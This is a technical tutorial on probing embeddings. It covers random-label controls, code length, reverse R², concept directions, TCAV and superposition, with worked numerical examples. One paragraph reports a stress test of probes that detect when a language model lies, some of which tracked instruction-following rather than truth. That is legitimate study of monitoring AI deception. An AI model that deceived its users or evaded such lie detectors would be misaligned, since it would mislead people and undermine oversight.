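Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the solution to probes with too much capacity, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses it as the main measure when probing for psychological properties of words. For text embeddings, a more demanding test would assign the random labels by a attribute that many texts share, such as publication or author. If a probe easily learns random labels assigned by publication, it could also be recognizing publications when it seems to detect sports.

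### Counting the effort

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, sending a label that the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability near 1 would take almost none. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it to him.

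The online code includes this cost without sending the probe. Alice sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K classes. She and Bob both train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

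where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. In the experiments the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 texts with yes-or-no labels, and Alice sends the first 100 labels in 100 bits. If a probe trained on those gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 300 texts, sending their labels takes 97 bits. If the retrained probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the last 600, sending those takes 44 bits, for a total of 241. With a probe that learned more slowly, giving probabilities of 0.5 and then 0.6, the total would be 842 bits. That probe might still reach the same accuracy if it had enough data.

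Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. On the first layer above, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. When they tried ten sizes of probe on the context-free vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

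They also tried a code that sends the probe's weights explicitly and drops unneeded units. From two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Code length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, replacing the weights of ELMo's upper layers with random ones lowered tagging accuracy on the first layer by only 2 points, but made the code about 50 percent longer. However, code length grows with the number of texts and classes, so comparisons make sense only within one dataset. The code is also short for any property that is easy to learn, including one that merely accompanies the property of interest.

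### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They take the aim of probing to be to estimate how much a vector R reveals about a property T, which information theory defines as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of H(T | R). On this view, one should always use the best probe available, and it makes no sense to ask whether the embedding encodes the property or the probe learned it.

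If an encoder always gives different texts different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about a property as the text does, and no experiment is needed to show this. They can't contain more, because the encoder computes them from the text and processing can't add information. They can't contain less, because one could in principle work back from the vectors to the text. The same argument would apply to an encrypted copy of the text.

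The proof covers the full set of word vectors that BERT computes for a sentence. For a single embedding of a long document, equality is an idealization, because a fixed number of coordinates with limited precision can't distinguish all long texts. The upper limit still applies to such an embedding.

In practice, probes are imperfect and trained on limited data, so their results do differ between sets of vectors. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either set of vectors, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9 percent of the original uncertainty. In Turkish it did worse, leaving 0.36 bits where fastText left 0.23. An ideal probe could not do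 worse with BERT, because BERT's vectors also identify the word, so the Turkish result shows how far a trained probe can be from ideal. The comparison also shows that part of speech is a poor test of whether an encoder uses context, because it can usually be predicted from the word alone.

Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's reasons for distrusting probes with low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspected that the probe itself was combining separate clues, which would misrepresent ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead than a simpler one.

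Pimentel and colleagues are right about how much information a vector contains, but few people who use embeddings need to know that. An encoder can make information easier to use without adding any, as Alain and Bengio illustrate by comparing a photograph with a printout of its bytes. Search engines and small classifiers do only simple calculations with an embedding, so they benefit from properties that are easy to extract and can miss the rest. Pimentel and colleagues agree that research should turn to ease of extraction, though they don't define it. Code length is one reasonable definition, since the code is short when a probe can learn the property from few examples.

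### Why random features can be enough

Even a property that is easy to extract may play little part in how the vectors are organized. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a known result about random features. If a vector has enough coordinates, each a different random non-linear function of the input, a weighted sum of them can closely approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe can therefore score well on a wide enough encoder even if the encoder was never trained.

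They demonstrated this by recovering the horizontal and vertical positions of points in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small network with random weights, and fitted a linear probe to the network's output. R² rose with the network's width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100, which left little room for a trained network to do better.

They then predicted in the opposite direction, from the two positions to the whole vector. For a vector f and properties z, the result is

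reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

where E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the best linear map and constant. For the random network, reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Anyone could read the positions from its vectors, but they accounted for only a fifth of the variation. At a width of 1,024, a network trained to report the positions reached 0.78, and 0.99 if training also penalized large weights.

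Forward and reverse scores can differ this much because a forward probe can use only the relevant coordinates, while reverse R² covers all of them. Suppose a vector has 100 coordinates with equal variance, where two are the positions and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A forward probe uses only those two coordinates and scores 1, while reverse R² is 2/100, or 0.02.

Kutluozen and colleagues recommend three measures alongside the usual score:

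- **Reverse R², compared with its ceiling.** A linear map from r independent properties can't explain more variation than the r directions in which the vectors vary most, so the share of variation in those directions is the highest possible score.
- **Spectral concentration.** This is the average share of each of those r directions that the properties explain linearly. It is high if the vectors vary mainly with the properties.
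- **Transfer.** A probe trained under one condition should still work under another.

All their tests on real models used vision encoders. In one test, they generated cartoon scenes of people and animals in underwater and Western styles, with matching layouts, and probed for the figures' positions. The encoder DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88 but a reverse R² of only 0.18, compared with 0.33 and 0.02 for an untrained copy. In the underwater scenes, DINOv3 reached 35 percent of its ceiling and the untrained copies reached 5 percent. When they averaged DINOv3's vectors over the parts of the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, these correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Results on three standard sets of generated images were less clear, and on two of them the untrained network had the higher reverse R².

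At 768 coordinates, the untrained encoder was still far behind on the ordinary forward score. The random-feature argument holds in the limit of very wide vectors, but at realistic sizes it is still useful to compare with an untrained copy, especially for properties more complicated than a point's position in a square.

We shouldn't expect a high reverse R² from a text embedding, because whether a text is about sports can't explain much of a vector that must also distinguish recipes from tax forms. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose encoders to score near 1 either. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher forward R² and a lower reverse R². For text, transfer is probably the most useful of the three measures, because representing other things doesn't lower an embedding's score.

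### Reading a correlate

Probes for language proficiency do badly on such a test. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text had a proficiency level on the European scale, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2, and they merged the top two levels. They trained five types of probe, linear and non-linear, on the activations of seven embedding models, and compared them with a classifier that used only text length, average sentence length and average word length.

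The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large errors more than small ones. It is 1 if every level is right and 0 if agreement is no better than chance.

| | New texts from the same corpora | Texts from a corpus left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes beat the surface features by 0.141 on familiar corpora, but by only 0.043 on an unfamiliar one. Larger models and non-linear probes didn't solve the problem.

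The probe may be relying on differences between the corpora, which vary in language, topic, rating method and mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, for example, 96 percent of the texts are at A2 or B1. A probe that recognizes Italian can therefore guess the level fairly well without detecting how good the writing is, but this shortcut fails on a new corpus.

Part of the drop may have another cause, such as raters in different places using B1 slightly differently. The surface features also lost about a quarter of their score, although they can't directly recognize a language or topic. But the probes lost about a third, and a good general measure of proficiency would probably not end up scoring so close to a word count.

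A test that separates the property from its correlate would expose this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) requires that the probe's score stay the same when a correlated property changes and the property itself does not. Random-label controls and code length wouldn't have exposed the problem, because language and topic really are in the vectors and are easy to read.

The same problem affects probes for detecting when a language model is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested earlier probes on a model that plays a character with false beliefs. Most had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94, but some fell below chance on a variant of the test. The probes seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following its instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth. A new probe, trained on examples in which truth and instructions conflict, reached an AUC of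 0.976 on the variant.

Some probes do transfer to other datasets. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe for causal direction trained on one collection of questions had 84 and 91 percent accuracy on two types of question from another collection, where guessing would give 50 percent. It worked at layer 24 of the model but was close to chance up to layer 16, so a probe that fails to transfer at one layer may still transfer at another.

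### Checks for a probing result

These checks concern what a probe reads; whether the model uses that property is a separate question, which requires changing the vectors.

- **Simple baselines.** Run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder, and on word counts and text length. *Excess Separability* (2026) goes further and requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the groups.
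- **Separate training and test sets.** Keep related items on the same side of the split. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, never tested a probe on activations from a question it had seen in training.
- **Repetition.** Retrain with different random seeds and report the spread. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained each probe 50 times. With averaged word vectors, their AUC for detecting a replaced word was 0.529, compared with 0.499 for random vectors, a difference that was statistically significant but tiny.
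- **Effort.** Report how accuracy grows with the number of labelled texts, or the code length.
- **Transfer.** Test on texts from a source that played no part in training, and on texts where the property and its likeliest correlate disagree.
- **Caution about failure.** A low score from a linear probe shows only that this probe couldn't read the property from these vectors.

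## Finding the direction that stands for a category

To learn how an embedding changes as a text expresses a concept more strongly, researchers look for a concept direction, a vector along which the concept is supposed to vary. Even a sound probing result doesn't show this change. The best-known concept directions come from embeddings of single words.

### Word analogies

In many sets of word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

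emb(woman) − emb(man) ≈ emb(queen) − emb(king)

Analogy tests use this. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the computer calculates emb(woman) − emb(man) + emb(king) and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. With the invented vectors man = (1, 1.2), woman = (1, −0.9), king = (3, 1) and queen = (3, −1), the result is (3, −1.1), which is very close to queen.

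How well this works depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2014 word vectors GloVe scored 75 percent on one analogy test but under 30 percent on BATS, a larger collection of grammatical and semantic relations. BATS was introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016). A few examples like king and queen therefore don't show that every relation has its own direction.

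One problem is that a single pair of words is a noisy sample. "King" is also a chess piece and "Queen" a rock band, so the difference between their vectors contains more than gender. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, found that using a single pair is sensitive to such quirks and that averaging over several pairs gives better results.

### Three recipes

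The same idea carries over to whole texts. Write h(x) for the embedding of a text x. There are three common ways to find a direction v for a concept such as "sports":

1. **Difference of means.** Average the embeddings of the sports texts to get μ⁺, average those of the other texts to get μ⁻, and take v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
2. **Classifier weights.** Train a linear probe to separate the two groups and take its weight vector, v = w.
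3. **Matched pairs.** Collect n pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and average the differences: v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

Researchers usually scale v to length 1, because only its direction matters. All three recipes assume that the concept has a direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

The third recipe is arithmetically the same as the first one applied to paired texts, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In the pair "The striker signed a new contract" and "The violinist signed a new contract", whatever the two embeddings share cancels out. Ordinary sports texts and tax forms, by contrast, differ in length, style and vocabulary as well as subject, and the difference of means includes all of these differences.

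Few concepts come in pairs, which limits this method. Lee and colleagues point out that pairs suit concepts such as gender, but not a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also hard to say what a two-page match report would look like if it were about something else.

### A small example where the recipes disagree

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. Sports texts scatter around (1, 0) and other texts around (−1, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a text that is unusually high on one coordinate tends to be high on the other too.

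The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). If both groups follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a group. Here Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (5.56, −4.44), which points along (1, −0.8). The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees.

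The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so by itself it doesn't indicate whether a text is about sports, but the classifier uses it to correct the first coordinate. For example, a text about taxes at (0.6, 1.8) has a positive first coordinate, so the difference of means puts it on the sports side. Its second coordinate is also high, which suggests that something unrelated to sports has raised both. The classifier's score is 0.6 − 0.8×1.8 = −0.84, which correctly puts the text on the non-sports side. The classifier is right 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the difference of means.

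Matched pairs would also give (1, 0) here. The two recipes give different directions when the groups differ in something besides the concept. Suppose all the sports texts come from one newspaper, whose style adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, and the other texts come from sources whose style subtracts 0.5. The group means are then (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The matched pairs come from a single source, so style cancels out. The table shows the direction from each recipe and its accuracy, with the threshold halfway between the groups.

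| Recipe | Same style in both groups | Sports texts from one newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0), 84% | (1, 0.5), 81% |
| Classifier weights | (1, −0.8), 95% | (1, −0.5), 87% |
| Matched pairs | (1, 0), 84% | (1, 0), 84% |

In the last column, the three recipes all give different directions. Only the matched pairs still give the direction in which sports itself moves an embedding, and that direction is not the most accurate one.

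### Reading a concept and describing it

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the disagreement with an example from brain measurement. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a large weight even though it doesn't measure the signal at all, so a surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where the signal comes from might cut in the wrong place.

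The weights can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, the first measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04. The best classifier, whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a pattern. For an embedding, the filter is the best way to read whether a text is about sports, and the pattern is how the vector shifts when it is. A filter w can be converted into a pattern a:

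a ∝ Σₓ w

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors, with both groups together. In the two-coordinate example without the newspaper, Σₓ has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), so the conversion recovers the direction (1, 0).

Σₓw is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, so we can compute it without computing all of Σₓ, which has more than a million distinct entries for an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Using the true labels instead of the scores gives a multiple of the difference of means, so the first recipe already yields a pattern. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but we can't assume this of an embedding.

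In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means with classifier weights on trained image networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of birds with exchangeable parts. They then computed the activations for the same image with and without the concept, and took the difference as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on all three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

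The classifier weights also depend on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 shrinks its weight but makes its component of the difference of means 1,000 times larger. Rescaling the coordinates beforehand brought the classifier weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between matched examples. But that difference is the right standard for learning how a vector changes when the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues recommend using classifier weights to decide whether a concept is present, and the difference of means when the direction itself matters.

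### Testing whether a classifier responds to a concept

A concept direction can also help explain another program that uses the embeddings. Suppose a company embeds its customers' emails, and a small neural network uses the embeddings to mark some emails as urgent. The company may want to know whether an angry tone makes the network more likely to mark an email as urgent.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for such questions called TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors. They applied it to image classifiers, but the steps are the same for emails:

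1. Collect some angry emails and some random ones.
2. Embed them all, train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, and scale its weight vector to length 1. This is the concept activation vector v.
3. For every email x in the class "urgent", compute S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v, where g is the network's score for "urgent" before it becomes a probability.
4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of these emails for which S(x) is positive.
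5. Repeat the whole procedure with new random emails, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the embedding. Its dot product with v, called a directional derivative, measures how fast the score rises when the embedding moves a tiny step in the direction of anger.

Take the match report at (2, 1, 2), the interview at (1, 2, 2), the tax form at (−2, 2, 1) and the sports direction v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose all three texts belong to the same class, and a network's score for that class is the first coordinate times the third. The gradient is then (h₃, 0, h₁), so S is 0.8h₃ + 0.6h₁. This is 2.8 for the match report, 2.2 for the interview and −0.4 for the tax form. Two of the three values are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

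Many classifiers built on embeddings are linear, and the TCAV score is much less useful for these. The gradient of a linear score is the same weight vector u for every text, so S is always u · v and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Even a meaningless direction gets one of these scores, so a single run can't distinguish it from a real concept. Across repetitions, meaningless directions should give a mixture of zeros and ones, while a real concept gives the same score nearly every time. With a linear classifier, it is simpler to report u · v itself.

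The score also counts only signs, so a concept that barely affects the network can score as high as one that affects it strongly. And it describes the effect of moving the embedding, though there may be no email with the resulting embedding.

To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions got less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose accordingly. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the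 pixels that matter most, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In two widely used image classifiers, the method also found plausible associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, and troubling ones, such as women with aprons. The significance test removed a high score for dots in the zebra class.

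*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different test, comparing the scores with those of directions trained to separate one random set from another. Either test can show that a direction gives stable results, but not that it stands for anger. If angry emails tend to be long, a direction for length would be just as stable.

### Directions that stand for a correlate

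In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how often this goes wrong. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings, they trained a logistic regression on ResNet-50 activations from 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 200 other images.

All 148 training sets were perfectly separable because the activations have far more coordinates than there were images. The same would happen with 100 texts and embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Many different directions then fit the training data without error, and the training algorithm determines which one results.

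They then trained a second probe for each object, using only images without that object. For horses, they ran the first probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. The second probe learned to separate these from other images without horses. Across all the objects, the second probes detected the real object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the first probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

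Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from correlates, such as the grass around a horse. They are probably right, but this experiment doesn't prove it. It used the first probe to select the false positives, so they lie far along that probe's direction. A second probe trained on them would point partly in the same direction even if that direction represented only horses.

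Their test with new backgrounds is better evidence, because they cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds, where grass no longer helps to find a horse. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50, and the average cosine similarity between the directions for different objects. The third recipe trains the direction to respond at positions inside the object's outline.

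| Recipe | Original images | New backgrounds | Similarity between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.21 |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.34 |

On new backgrounds, the two standard recipes were only slightly better than guessing. The network's unfamiliarity with such odd images could explain some of the drop, but the direction fitted to outlines lost only 4 points, so the backgrounds must have mattered a lot. The recipe that was most accurate on ordinary images therefore wasn't the one that best captured the object. Using the same weights at every position improved all three recipes on new backgrounds by at most 2 points.

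More training images improved the classifier weights but barely helped the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but a classifier has to adjust its boundary to classify that image correctly.

The two studies involve different kinds of disturbance, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Pahde and colleagues found. The difference of means averages out anything unrelated to the concept but includes anything that tends to occur with it, like the newspaper's style in the small example. Pahde and colleagues themselves added the concepts to the images, so probably less occurred along with them than with a horse in a real photograph.

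One could test a sports direction in text embeddings in a similar way, using sports texts without scores or team names and business texts full of sporting metaphors. The business texts can also serve as difficult negative examples in the training set.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair a direction by subtracting the part it shares with the one learned from false positives:

v_new = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

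where both vectors have length 1. For cars, generated images that strongly activated the original direction showed vegetation and stretches of road, and these were much less prominent after the subtraction. They note that this may work no better than simply training on more difficult negatives.

Another of their checks makes a change that shouldn't affect the concept, such as flipping an image, and measures how far the change moves the activations along the direction. If Δᵢ is the change in the vector for example i, the score is

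R = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |v · Δᵢ| / ‖Δᵢ‖

A score of 1 means that the change has no effect along v. For language models, they suggest probes that aren't affected by misspellings, capital letters or even the language of the text. High scores need to be compared with that of a random direction, which would be about 0.97 in a space of 1,000 dimensions because two random directions there are almost at right angles. The classifier weights scored 0.94 and the difference of means scored 0.91 when the change was a new background.

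They also measured how much of the evidence for an object came from the part of the image that contained it. With the classifier weights, the share was only 16 percent. Something similar is possible for encoders that use mean pooling followed only by linear maps, as EmbeddingGemma does. If W is the combined linear map and xᵢ are the token vectors, then apart from any final rescaling

v · h = (1/n) Σᵢ v · Wxᵢ

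so the sports score is an exact average of one score per token. If the highest scores fall on the newspaper's name, the direction is suspect. But, as with token matching, a high score on a token doesn't prove that this word is responsible.

The easiest check is to sort new examples by their similarity to the direction and look at them. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction was closely associated with suits. Looking at the middle of the list as well as the top is useful because extreme examples may not be typical.

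### Different layers can give different answers

A final embedding comes from a single layer, but researchers who work with activations have to choose which layer to use. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether directions for the same concept in two layers have the same effect on the network. They added the direction for "striped" to the activations in one layer of ResNet-50, ran the network up to a later layer, and compared the result with that of adding the later layer's own "striped" direction there. The results differed, and even the later direction that gave the closest match didn't remove the difference completely.

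Nicolson and colleagues also proved that an exact match for every input requires the computation between the layers to be linear, except for a component that repeats at regular intervals along the direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Directions from different layers are still more alike than random ones, and the researchers suspect that these directions capture different aspects of the concept.

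TCAV scores can depend on the layer. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to make the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely when scored in a late layer, but appeared to have no effect when scored in earlier layers. Probe accuracy was above 96 percent in every layer tested, so it did not help in choosing between these results.

To measure how common such disagreement is, they computed

consistency = |2(q − 0.5)|

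where q is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average score of random directions. If three layers out of four agree, the consistency is 0.5, and if they split evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.87 for ResNet-50, over 16 concepts and 6 classes. For 14 percent of the combinations, however, it was 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and drawing no conclusion when they disagree.

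### Entangled concepts and the choice of comparison

A direction that captures its concept may also capture others. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of generated images of shapes with various colours and textures. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were unrelated, one on images in which only triangles could be red, and one on images in which red and triangles always appeared together. Measured by cosine similarity, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, the two directions were almost as similar to each other as repeated estimates of the same direction.

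This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had consistently high scores, as they should. In the second, red had a high score too. Yet that network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using colour. The high score for red seems to come from the overlap between the directions.

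The directions for different colours tended to have negative similarities to each other, since a shape can have only one colour. The direction for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking that the similarities between the directions for related concepts make sense. For text, one would expect "football" to be close to "sports" and "formal" to be opposed to "informal".

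This check exposed a problem in a medical example. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize melanoma and looked for directions for the features that dermatologists use, with 70 images per feature. The probes were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when experts had labelled those images as lacking the feature. But with the labelled images, the direction for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, the opposite feature. Both had been compared with the same images, in which no such vessels were visible, so both directions may partly have stood for visible vessels of any kind. Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of directions could support a meaningful TCAV score.

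Sentiment could easily cause the same problem in text embeddings. Suppose positive reviews average (1, 1), negative reviews (−1, 1) and neutral product descriptions (0, −1). Subtracting the neutral average gives a positive direction of (1, 2) and a negative direction of (−1, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, because both mostly reflect that the text expresses an opinion. Subtracting the negative average from the positive one instead removes this shared part and leaves (2, 0). Kim and colleagues call a direction found by comparing two concepts a relative concept activation vector, and recommend it for closely related concepts such as brown hair and black hair.

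## Whether concepts are represented as single directions

Methods for finding a concept direction always return one, even if the network represents the concept in some other way. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks do represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

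The strong form of the hypothesis is that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, and the weak form is that it represents some features this way. If the strong form were true, a linear probe that failed despite plenty of data would show that the network doesn't use the concept, and a full list of directions would account for everything a vector represents. If only the weak form is true, it is still worth looking for a direction, but each concept needs its own test, and a failed probe may mean only that the network represents the concept in another way.

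### More directions than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and people can name far more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Random directions show how much room this creates. Suppose each of m vectors has d coordinates, and a coin flip sets each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that

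chance that some pair has a cosine beyond ±μ ≤ m² exp(−dμ²/2)

With 768 coordinates, 3 million vectors and μ = 0.3, the chance is below 1 percent. So 3 million directions can fit in 768 dimensions with every pair more than 72 degrees apart.

Concepts interfere with each other when their directions are not exactly orthogonal. Suppose a text's vector is the sum of the directions for the concepts it expresses. Its projection onto the sports direction is then the true sports value plus a small contribution from every other concept present. If the cosines can reach 0.3, four other concepts could add as much as 1.2, more than a sports value of 1. The error is usually much smaller, about 0.07 for four random directions in this space, because most of the cosines are close to zero and the contributions partly cancel.

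Garg and colleagues calculated how many coordinates a vector needs to rule out large errors altogether. They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active at once, and require a linear probe to read each one with an error below ε. Random directions achieve this, except with probability δ, if

d = (2k²/ε²) (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, this formula gives:

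| Features stored | Active at once | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 6,447 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 9,210 |
| 1 million | 10 | 25,789 |

Storing a thousand times as many features takes only 43 percent more coordinates, but doubling the number of features active at once takes four times as many coordinates. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can do much better, since the number of coordinates, d, must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. Reading the features with a non-linear method takes only about k log(m/k) coordinates.

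Concept directions don't have to be nearly at right angles for probes to read them separately. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a vector and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and a probe with weights (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Each concept's probe does have to be at right angles to the other concepts' directions. Haufe and colleagues draw the same distinction between a filter (here, the probe) and a pattern (the concept direction).

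The limited number of dimensions is therefore a poor argument against the strong form, at least if each text expresses few concepts. But the calculation assumes that the vector is a sum of directions, so it isn't evidence that real networks represent concepts this way.

### Matched pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect reading a concept with changing it. They start from the last step of a language model, which has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every word y it could produce next. The probability of each word is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so

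log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the word vectors of all matched pairs for gender, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ in the same direction v. The dot product of λ with v is then proportional to the log-odds of the feminine word in each pair, so v works as a linear probe without training. It also avoids relying on features that merely correlate with gender. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe might learn to use signs of French, but v would not.

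Adding v to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it may also change the odds of other words. Suppose the word vectors are king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 1), and in French roi = (0, 1) and reine = (1, 2). The step from the male word to the female word is (1, 1) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" over "king". In this example, the direction for changing gender without changing language, (1, 0), is therefore different from the direction for reading gender, (1, 1).

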